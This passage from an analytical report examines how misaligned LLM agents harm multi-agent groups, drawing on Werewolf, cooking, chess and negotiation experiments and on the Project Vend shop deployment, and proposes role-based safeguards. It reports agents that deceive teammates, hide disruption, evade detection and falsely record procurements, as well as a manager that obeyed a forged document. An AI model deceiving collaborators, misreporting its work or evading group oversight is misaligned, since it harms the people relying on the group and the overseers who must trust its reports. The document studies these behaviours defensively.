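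If one of the three agents is always wrong, the group's chance of success falls from 72.9% to zero in series, but only from 99.9% to 99% (1 − 0.1²) in parallel.

Almost all of this protection depends on the assumption that the last agent recognises the right answer. The table also covers a last agent that follows the majority on a question with two possible answers, and a last agent that picks at random.

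| Arrangement | All three aligned | One always wrong | Harm in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 72.9% | 0% | 72.9 |
| Parallel, last agent recognises the right answer | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| Parallel, last agent follows the majority | 97.2% | 81.0% | 16.2 |
| Parallel, last agent picks at random | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the deciding agent often has trouble recognising the correct evidence. The extra link raised success by about 66.5 points when the worker's evidence was missing from the main path, but by only about 42 points when it arrived altered. With altered evidence, the deciding agent had two conflicting versions instead of one.

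Whether the agents' mistakes are independent also matters. Three copies of one model that make the same mistakes are right 90% of the time in parallel, no more often than one copy. The last agent is honest in every row of the table, and if it is the bad one, the group fails in any arrangement. Huang and colleagues put the fault in an agent that did the work, such as a debater or a programmer, and never in the judge, so their small figure for hierarchies does not measure the effect of a bad agent at the top.

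### From faults to agents with their own aims

Both structural studies used cooperative tasks in which something went wrong. Huang and colleagues instructed some agents to make hidden errors. Those agents resemble an agent with a malevolent objective, but no agent in either study gained anything from a wrong answer.

The effect of a single path should carry over, because it doesn't depend on why the information is bad. If the whole group relies on one agent for its supplier data, that agent can mislead everyone, whether it is careless, selfish or hostile. A second source that the agent doesn't control helps. Zhou and colleagues' extra link would protect a group against a verifier that distorts the evidence, but not against a dishonest worker, because both paths would carry the same lie. To protect itself against the worker, the group needs another agent that does the work separately, like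 the second debater.

The percentages don't carry over to mixed-motive groups. Random faults hit important and unimportant messages alike, while a self-interested agent can be accurate for months and then distort the one figure that matters to it. Random faults also have no common motive, whereas two purchasing agents that both profit from a high budget estimate may inflate it independently and appear to confirm each other. The last agent may also have no right answer to recognise. It can check whether a program runs, but how to divide a budget among five departments depends partly on whose interests count, and the last agent may represent one of the departments.

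Duplicating a job can also make moral hazard worse. Suppose vetting now costs only $10 and still saves the company $300. The vetting agent's department gets back $60, so even a selfish agent does the work. The company then adds a second vetting agent that catches 90% of the same problems. The first agent's check now saves only another $30, which still justifies its cost to the company, but the department gets back only $6 of that, less than the $10 it pays. A selfish agent would stop checking and rely on the second agent. The second agent faces the same calculation, so the company may get less vetting than it expects.

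## Whether the other agents notice and recover

The damage a misaligned agent does also depends on how the other agents respond. Suppose one purchasing agent keeps ordering things that its department doesn't need. To limit the loss, the other agents first have to notice that the budget is running down too fast, then trace the problem to that agent rather than to higher prices or another department. Finally, they have to reorganise, for example by reserving money for essential orders. If they succeed at each step 80% of the time, they get through all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Even then, they lose whatever the agent spent before they acted.

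A group that notices a problem may still fail to recover from it. Borah's peasants could see a greedy king draining the pool, but the rules gave them no useful way to respond. A group that blames the wrong agent can end up worse off than one that notices nothing, because it loses a good member's help and keeps the bad member.

### What gives a disloyal player away

In the Werewolf experiment, Fauchard and colleagues also examined whether a player's changed objective could be detected. Each player writes private reasoning before it speaks. They converted these texts and the public statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and had an algorithm sort them into three clusters. The clusters of private reasoning largely matched the three objectives, except that a Werewolf that wanted to survive was hard to tell from a loyal one, since both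 need the village to lose. The public statements of loyal, selfish and malevolent players overlapped heavily, and how often a player spoke did not consistently indicate its objective.

The clear separation in the reasoning may partly come from the prompts. Several of the published examples restate the player's assigned goal, such as a selfish Villager's "My sole objective is survival." An algorithm can sort such texts without detecting any difference in strategy. An agent that acquired its objective in training might never state it so plainly.

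The overlap in public statements shows that misaligned players have no telltale way of talking, but a listener might still catch them by comparing their claims with later events. The overlap doesn't measure whether claims are true, since a Seer's claim that it checked a player and found them innocent has the same embedding either way.

Actions revealed more. Selfish Doctors protected themselves, and malevolent players voted very differently from loyal ones. But votes and night actions are secret, so the other players couldn't see the best evidence. The votes that misaligned players received hardly changed, which suggests that nobody suspected them more than usual.

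Players rarely reported a misaligned player even when asked directly. Twice a day, Fauchard and colleagues asked every player whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning a misaligned player. The question described both selfish and malevolent Rogues and explained that a Werewolf hiding its identity is not one. The players did not remember their answers, so the question could not affect the game. For every model, role and objective, the players who were not misaligned said in more than 90% of their answers that there was no Rogue.

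This is a poor result, but it would be easier to interpret if we knew how often players reported a Rogue when there was none. If players reported one 1% of the time in loyal games and 9% of the time in the others, someone who collected their answers over many games could still learn something from them. The prompt also told players to answer "None" if everyone seemed to be acting in line with their role, and halfway through the first day's debate they had little evidence that anyone was not.

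### When everyone expects lies

Werewolf players expect lies, which makes a traitor harder to identify because its lies look like ordinary play. A malevolent Seer that accuses an innocent player behaves just as a Werewolf posing as the Seer would. The village may still vote the Seer out, but only because it mistakes the Seer for a Werewolf. Not knowing the Seer's true role, the village would then believe that one Werewolf remained when there were still two.

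The same problem arises wherever agents have partly conflicting interests. Suppose one purchasing agent in ten is misaligned, and a misaligned agent gives a false figure in 60% of its reports. In a group with a single shared goal, aligned agents might give a false figure only by mistake, say in 2% of reports. Catching an agent in one false figure then raises the probability that it is misaligned from 10% to 77%. If aligned agents instead exaggerate their departments' needs in 40% of reports, catching one false figure raises that probability only to 14%.

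Agents can mislead one another frequently without being instructed to. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had personal agents assign the members of a small team to two tasks. Two members, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague privately that they refused to work with Bob because of harassment, but one of them had to work with him. Another agent kept asking for reasons. The 140 agents representing Alice or Carol ran on seven open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the 135 that tried to keep their employee from working with Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, for example that their employee was especially suited to the other task.

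These agents were trying to serve the people they represented, as their role requires, so giving a false reason is weak evidence that such an agent is misaligned. Carol's agent had no way to check the claim about Alice's suitability, because the evidence against it was in Alice's private messages. Even access to an agent's reasoning might not settle the matter, because the agents often acknowledged the evidence against their claims in their reasoning and still concluded that the claims were not false.

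### Three bad cooks

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied a group whose members share a goal and can see what everyone does. Four agents have three minutes to serve as many onion and tomato soups as they can. Player 1 fetches onions, Player 2 fetches tomatoes, Player 3 slices them, and Player 4 cooks and serves. They chat while they work. The main experiment used GPT-5.4 mini for all four agents and covered 720 games, 30 for each combination of three kitchens, four versions of Player 2 and two prompts.

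Player 2 was either loyal or misaligned in one of three ways. The Reneger promises to do one job and does another. The Misallocator does its own job but also takes over its teammates' jobs. The Disruptor keeps to its job and says nothing false, but it leaves ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, so the others have to fetch them. Each type misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps. The table gives averages over the three kitchens with the ordinary prompt.

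| Player 2 | Soups served | First sign of awareness (action number, out of 250) | Teammates named Player 2 | Named it and described the problem in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 7.4 | | | |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

Another table in the paper swaps the soup figures for the Reneger and the Misallocator and gives 52 instead of 42, so their order is uncertain. Only the Disruptor reduced output significantly in all three kitchens. It also did the most damage and went unnoticed the longest with the full GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, which are all weaker than the best models of late 2026.

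The high naming rates don't mean that the others recognised a misaligned teammate. When a program detected a stall, such as an idle pot, it prompted an agent to speak, and the agent had to address one teammate by name. Even asking Player 2 to bring a tomato slice counts as naming it. The researchers coded messages only from games with a misaligned Player 2, so they didn't measure how often teammates named a loyal one. Teammates in a busy kitchen could also name a loyal Player 2 most of the time.

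Agents found it harder to describe the problem, and the difficulty depended on where the evidence was. The Reneger's next move contradicts its words, as when it promises to handle the pot and then walks off to the onions. The Misallocator looks hard-working, and its teammates at first adjusted their own jobs to fit around it. With the Disruptor, the cook sees only that a tomato slice is missing, but the cause is a tomato that somebody put down in the wrong place several steps earlier. In 64 of 90 games with a Disruptor, the agents repeated a request without adding new information.

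Such requests could not have worked anyway, because nothing in the chat could change what Player 2 did. Its teammates could recover only by working around it. In 48% of the messages correcting the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan instead of instructing Player 2. Agents can do this without identifying a teammate as misaligned, as long as they notice the tomatoes aren't coming.

Heo and colleagues conclude that a group recovers only if a single message both names the culprit and describes the problem. Their averages support this for the Reneger. Among the games in which teammates named it, groups made 6.4 soups on average when there was such a message and about 4.8 when there wasn't. The same differences for the Misallocator (6.4 versus 5.9) and the Disruptor (5.0 versus 4.6) could easily be due to chance. The direction of cause is also unclear, since agents may find it easier to work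 out what is wrong when the kitchen is running smoothly.

The main experiment always made Player 2 the misaligned agent, so it can't show which position is hardest to detect. A small pilot tried the other positions, with five games per kitchen for each combination. The Reneger's teammates noticed a problem after 44 to 50 actions in every position. The Disruptor's teammates noticed after 72 to 77 actions when it had either of the two fetching jobs, 118 when it was the cook, and 138 when it was the slicer. The slicer and the cook help with fetching at the start, so their early misbehaviour can look like clumsy help. Despite the later detection, groups with a disruptive slicer or cook served slightly more soups (5.2 and 5.0) than groups with a disruptive fetcher (4.4 and 4.7). The four positions differ more in their tasks than in their power, so even a larger pilot would not show how well an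 agent with a veto or private information can hide.

### Secret votes and an open kitchen

The two experiments measured detection differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The cooks were counted as spotting their bad teammate in about nine games out of ten, but they only had to complain to Player 2. A cook who complained may well have believed that Player 2 was loyal but slow. Werewolf players had to conclude that somebody's hidden objective differed from its role, and they almost never did.

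Detection should also be easier in the kitchen than in Werewolf, because every agent receives a record of what the others have done and a loyal cook has no reason to hide ingredients. In Werewolf, the revealing actions are secret, and loyal members of both teams have reasons to conceal things. The kitchen's program also handled part of the detection by determining when an agent should speak up.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by making the Werewolf votes public. Malevolent players voted so differently from loyal players that the village might then identify them. But they knew their votes were secret, and they might vote more carefully in public.

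### The price of suspicion

Heo and colleagues tried to help loyal agents notice misaligned teammates by using a stronger prompt. It told the loyal agents to name whoever was responsible for a breakdown, describe the problem and give an instruction.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested a simpler warning in chess. Four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents discuss four candidate moves and vote on which to play. In some games, an imposter among them argues for a weak move, and in some the prompt warns that there may be an imposter. The score is the group's median final advantage over 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. An agent playing alone scores 0.

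| Group | Ordinary prompt | Suspicious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, no misaligned agent | 8.0 soups | 5.0 soups |
| Cooking, Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Cooking, Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Cooking, Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Chess, no imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| Chess, less effective imposter | −116 | +72 |
| Chess, more effective imposter | −284.5 | +145 |

In both games, suspicion helped against most misaligned agents but hurt groups that had none. The cooks' output fell by 37.5% because they blamed one another for ordinary delays and interrupted one another with these accusations. In chess, warned agents accused honest teammates, and sometimes themselves, and generated 57% more reasoning text. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar trade-off. Its defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions among agents but tended to make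 the agents worse at collaborating.

A warning is therefore worthwhile only if misaligned agents are common enough. In the kitchen, groups given the stronger prompt make 3.0 fewer soups when everyone is loyal and 2.1 more when there is a Disruptor, so the prompt is worth using only if more than 59% of groups contain one. The same calculation for chess gives roughly 45% for the less effective imposter and 26% for the more effective one. These figures are rough because medians don't combine like averages. A designer who expects one group in twenty to have a misaligned member would do better without either prompt.

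The cooking figures are less certain than they look. Each row rests on 30 pairs of games, and under the ordinary prompt, groups with a Disruptor served 2.7 soups in this comparison but 4.7 in the main experiment. The stronger prompt produced almost no gain over 4.7. That prompt also listed broken promises, job takeovers and badly placed items as possible causes, so it gave the agents specific things to look for as well as urging them to assign blame.

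Suspicious groups also did worse with no misaligned member than with one in both the kitchen and chess tasks, except when compared with groups containing the kitchen's Disruptor. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that warned agents work together better when they can agree on whom to blame. With no real culprit, their accusations may be spread across the group. An experimenter who measured harm by role only in groups with the suspicious prompt could therefore get a negative figure, as if a misaligned agent had improved the group.

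Correctly assuring agents that their teammates are not imposters can still hurt the group. In some chess games, each agent received an estimate of how likely its teammates were to be imposters, which a small separate model generated from the discussion. When there was no imposter, the estimate was nearly always zero. Some agents took this as proof that their teammates were good at chess. Agents that had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time after such a report, compared with 31% without one, and the group's score fell from +198 to +93.

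The separate model was far more useful when it acted without telling the agents anything. It expelled any agent it rated as more likely than not to be an imposter. Against the more effective imposter, the group then scored +262, about the same as a group without an imposter. The model expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and expelled only one honest agent across all 20 games.

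Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that agents should not police themselves, but their comparison favours the outside model. In the expulsion games, one agent was the imposter throughout, so a single correct decision removed it permanently. In the other games, the imposter changed at random from move to move and the agents did not remember earlier discussions. They had to identify the imposter from a single exchange of messages and could not expel it. Agents that could remember who had argued for bad moves, and vote that agent out, might do considerably better.

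## Assigning roles and powers in deployed systems

Agents rarely recognise a misaligned agent in their group, and a warning that makes them suspicious can do a loyal group more harm than good. Designers therefore have good reason to limit in advance how much damage an agent in each role can do.

Suppose the company replaces its five departmental buyers with a purchasing group of four specialist agents. The group spends $1.2 million a year for the departments. The market researcher collects quotes from suppliers, and the negotiator agrees prices and signs contracts. The budget holder sees every request and then releases the money. The manager approves orders above $10,000 and can raise or cut the other agents' operating allowances.

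Each agent also has its own interest. The researcher's checks come out of its allowance, and the company rates the negotiator by the number of deals it closes. The budget holder also represents one of the five departments, and the manager has an interest in keeping its post.

Possible safeguards are tested, inferred or only argued, in order from strongest evidence to weakest. A safeguard is tested if experimenters varied the rule in groups of LLM agents and measured the result. It is inferred if it extends such a result, or experience from a real deployment, to a different rule or setting. It is only argued if it rests on reasoning or on how human institutions work.

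### The worst that each agent could do

| Role | Powers | Worst act, individualistic | Worst act, malevolent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget holder | Releases money after seeing all requests | Funds its own department first and leaves the others short | Spends the year's budget on useless orders, or releases nothing | A monthly ceiling for each department, with automatic payment of requests below it |
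| Market researcher | Alone sees suppliers' quotes | Passes on old prices to save the cost of checking | Invents quotes that favour a bad supplier | A second source for every large order |
| Negotiator | Agrees prices and signs contracts | Accepts high prices to close more deals | Signs a long contract at a ruinous price | Ceilings on a contract's total cost and length; quotes go straight to the budget holder |
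| Manager | Approves large orders and changes allowances | Trades approvals for support in keeping its post | Blocks essential orders and cuts the allowances of agents that work well | Cuts only after a recorded breach and with a public reason; a person reviews long delays |

An agent with a spending limit can still do harm by refusing to act. The budget holder's limit therefore includes automatic payment, and a person reviews orders that the manager holds up. With these rules, a malevolent budget holder could waste at most $100,000 in the first month instead of $1.2 million.

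Dividing the work this strictly can make agents less adaptable. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, who built the medical workflow with the senior clinician, agents with fixed roles kept to their own tasks even when instructions were ambiguous or conditions had changed. Groups followed clear assignments and adapted on their own when assignments were very vague, but they did worst when assignments were only partly specified. If a request says only "laptops", for example, the researcher may price the wrong kind and the negotiator may then secure a very good price for them. Giving every role an explicit right to stop and ask should help, though this is reasoning rather than a tested result, and each question would delay the order.

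### A managing agent in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices, run by a Claude agent called Claudius. Working alone, Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling at a loss. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, set sales targets and ruled on financial requests.

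After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price, while a discount gave up only part of it. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic concedes that this may have happened in spite of its manager. Nobody can isolate the manager's effect, because the model, the tools and the instructions also changed, and staff grew tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also considers a separate agent for custom merchandise a success, partly because that agent's job hardly overlapped with Claudius's.

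The manager's own position was also insecure. While staff were choosing a name for it, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how people had voted and announced that an employee was now the CEO. The project's overseers had to reinstate the manager. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later staged what a first-hand account in the Greek newspaper To Vima calls a "boardroom coup". They presented a forged document in which the board suspended the manager's power of approval, and the manager accepted it.

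A purchasing group's software should store the record of who holds which power, so that no message can change it. This recommendation is an inference from one deployment, and following it slows legitimate changes because a person has to enter them.

According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés where a lead agent supervises others that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. Much of this account rests on the company's own claims. In a trial with about 25 journalists, the company's agent Vendo rejected a forged letter that made a request look official. But it lost track when dozens of requests arrived at once, and recorded that it had procured items when it hadn't.

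None of these agents had a selfish or malevolent objective. The deployments show how a well-meaning manager can fail, but they don't measure the harm that a misaligned one would do.

### Ceilings on what one agent can take

Borah found that in the commons game, groups under a boss with a $30 limit outlasted groups under a king with no limit. Some groups with a boss still collapsed, which was possible because four agents taking $30 each could empty a pool of $120.

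Ceilings guarantee the pool's survival only if they add up to a sustainable amount. If four agents share a pool of size P that doubles after each round, the ceiling should be P/8 per agent. Even if all four take the maximum, half the pool is left, and it doubles back to P. The ceiling starts at $15 and shrinks if the pool does, so the agents can't shrink the pool however greedy they are. Borah tested only a fixed ceiling, so this version is an inference from the rules of the game.

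The rule can be simpler for a yearly budget, which isn't replenished during the year. If each of the five departments has a ceiling of $20,000 a month, their combined spending cannot exceed the budget. But a department with an urgent order for $35,000 has to wait, even if the other four are spending nothing. Departments could lend one another unused allowance, but an agent would have to approve the loans, and it could favour its allies.

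The ceiling should also cover every way of giving money away. In Anthropic's shop, discounts fell while refunds and store credits rose. Similarly, a negotiator with a limit only on the unit price could agree to a large cancellation fee to get a low price. Its limit should therefore apply to everything the company might owe under the contract.

Writing the limit into a prompt is not enough. Huang and colleagues warned agents not to collude on prices and to share scarce resources fairly, but the agents often kept exploiting the situation as long as they benefited and nothing enforced the warning. The payment system should reject any order above the limit, whatever the agents have agreed.

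### Second sources and direct paths for evidence

The group needs a second source to guard against a researcher that invents quotes, such as another agent that asks the supplier independently. If the risk is instead that the negotiator misreports genuine quotes, it is enough to also send the researcher's originals directly to the budget holder.

Experimenters have tested both arrangements only in cooperative tasks, so we are inferring that they would work in this group. The direct path takes little work to build, but the budget holder has more to read and needs a rule for deciding which version to believe when two conflict.

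The second source can be an ordinary record. Anthropic gave Claudius an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, to make it less likely to sell at a loss. In the Fortune trial Lichtenberg describes, a list of the suppliers' order confirmations would have exposed Vendo's false notes.

If a second agent has to check the research, checking all of it doubles the work. Random checks take less work but can miss an important lie. Suppose the second agent checks one quote in ten. A researcher that invents one quote a month has a 72% chance of being caught within a year (1 − 0.9¹²), but one that invents only one quote, for the year's largest contract, has a 10% chance. The second agent should therefore check every large order and only a sample of the small ones.

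The researchers also need a reason to do the checks. In Malenfant's game, an agent that investigated for its partner paid a fee and gave up the points it could have earned from an easy question of its own. When the fee was zero, Claude Opus 4.8 investigated every time, but Muse Spark 1.1 did so only 77% of the time, Fable 5 56% and Nemotron-3 Ultra 49%. Removing the fee is therefore not enough for every model. To persuade a self-interested researcher to check, the company has to pay more than the check costs plus what the researcher could have earned in the same time. Paying for every check encourages useless ones, but paying only for checks that improved a decision requires someone to work out what would have happened without them.

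### Sanctions, pay and terms for the manager

Only one agent in this group can punish, and some evidence supports keeping it that way. When Teo let every member of a group punish the others, contributions in the final round were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower than without punishment, whereas in the human study they were about twelve tokens higher. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor from the start, before anyone had a history. The models were small and from an older generation, so stronger ones may punish more sensibly.

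The manager should announce each cut and the reason for it. Seyedin and colleagues varied who could see each fine, and five of their six models had their lowest, or joint-lowest, rate of deceptive messages when everyone could. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 4.2% with public fines, 7.3% with anonymous ones and 11.3% when only the target knew. Overall, secrecy went with more deception, but the rate didn't rise steadily as less became visible. The evidence is weak because there were so few runs. A drawback of announcing cuts is that every department learns about the others' overspending and can work out how much the manager tolerates.

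The same study suggests that providing a public channel matters more than banning private messages, which agents use to trade votes for rewards. In groups without a manager, agents cooperated in an average of 59% of turns without communication, 70% with only private messages, and 92% with public messages, whether or not they could also write privately. Gemini cooperated less with only private messages (31.5%) than with no communication (55.5%). The purchasing group therefore needs a public channel, but these results don't show that closing the private one would help.

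More models offered private deals when the manager's post carried a salary, so Seyedin and colleagues also tested the effect of pay. They conclude that it matters whether the post pays or costs its holder anything, but not how much. They based this on comparing a cost of 5 tokens with a cost of 3, and did not compare small and large salaries. The results suggest that the company could give the manager no salary and refund what the manager spends on fines. The manager may then neglect the job, because an agent that gains nothing from the post has little reason to do it well.

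The elections in the study seldom replaced a manager, partly because the challengers split the vote. A vote on whether to keep or replace the manager avoids that split. If only the other three agents vote, two of them can remove the manager. Only argument supports this rule, and it would let two overspending agents remove a manager that fines them.

Seyedin and colleagues also recommend term limits but didn't test any. The closest thing in their experiments is a manager's post that rotates every round, and groups did worse with it than with a permanent or elected manager. A limit of several months would be less disruptive, but it would still remove good managers along with bad ones.

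### Mixing model families

Claudius's manager was supposed to stop unwise concessions but approved most of them. Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to its running on the same model as Claudius. The obvious remedy is to run the manager, or a second researcher agent, on a model from another family. Anthropic didn't test a different manager, so this remedy is an inference, and models from different companies may still share some errors.

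Seyedin and colleagues' experiments show that mixed groups can work together, but they don't show that such groups catch more errors. Telling the agents which model each of the others ran on made no difference, so there was no sign that they favoured their own model family. But these groups already cooperated in nearly every turn, so any favouritism would have been hard to detect.

Mixing models also brings in the weaknesses of each one. Groups of three Claude agents and two Qwen agents cooperated in 80% to 92% of turns, even with an elected manager, while groups of only Claude agents cooperated in nearly all turns. A weaker model also gets worse prices, as in the market among Anthropic's employees, so the company should not mix models at random. It could use the best bargainer as the negotiator and choose a manager from a different model family, provided that model also manages well.

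### Testing by role

Testing a model alone doesn't show whether it would exploit other agents or fail those who rely on its work. Testing it among equals is more realistic but doesn't show how it behaves when some agents have special powers. In Borah's game, all of GPT-5's groups of equals survived, but none of its groups under a king did. Several models also destroyed the pool even though they could calculate a sustainable catch, so testing whether a model knows the right answer isn't enough either. Carichon and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's alignment depends on its social setting and that researchers should evaluate it there. Their position paper has no experiments, but results like Borah's support it.

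The company can follow the Werewolf experiment of Fauchard and colleagues to measure how much harm a misaligned agent does in each role. It first runs the purchasing group with four aligned agents, for example through simulated years, and records how often the group stays within budget while filling the essential orders. It then repeats the test for each role, giving only the agent in that role a misaligned objective and leaving everything else unchanged.

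The objective has to mean the same thing in all four roles. "Get the most money for your department" suits the budget holder but makes no sense for a researcher without a department. "Your only goal is to keep your post" works for everyone, as does the malevolent "Make the group run out of money before the year ends." The aligned runs also show whether a model with neutral instructions behaves worse once it holds a powerful role.

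Two objectives and four roles give eight misaligned conditions, plus one baseline. The Werewolf study would have needed roughly 190 runs per condition to detect its average individualistic drop. Running all nine conditions that many times would take about 1,710 simulated years.

If the group uses four different models, the company also has to rotate them, or it can't tell a dangerous role from a bad model. Four arrangements are enough for each model to hold each role once:

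| Arrangement | Budget holder | Researcher | Negotiator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

The company calculates the harm in each of the four arrangements and then averages the results. This takes 6,840 runs and can still miss a bad combination, because it covers only four of the 24 possible arrangements.

The same test can show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the agent in a given role is misaligned. The safeguard improves the expected result if

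p × (harm without it − harm with it) > fall in the aligned group's result.

Suppose a spending ceiling reduces the harm from a selfish budget holder from 35 percentage points to 10, but also lowers the aligned group's success rate from 80% to 78% because urgent orders have to wait. The ceiling is worth having if p, the probability that the budget holder is selfish, is above 2/25, or 8%. That threshold depends on how bad a missed order is compared with an overspent budget, and p itself is hard to estimate.

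Fauchard and colleagues misaligned only one player at a time, and note that several misaligned players could behave differently together. In the purchasing group, a researcher could invent a quote that makes a bad contract look cheap, and the negotiator could sign it. Either agent's part would look reasonable to anyone who saw only that part. Testing every pair of roles adds six conditions for each objective, and the pairs to test first are those in which one agent is supposed to check the other.
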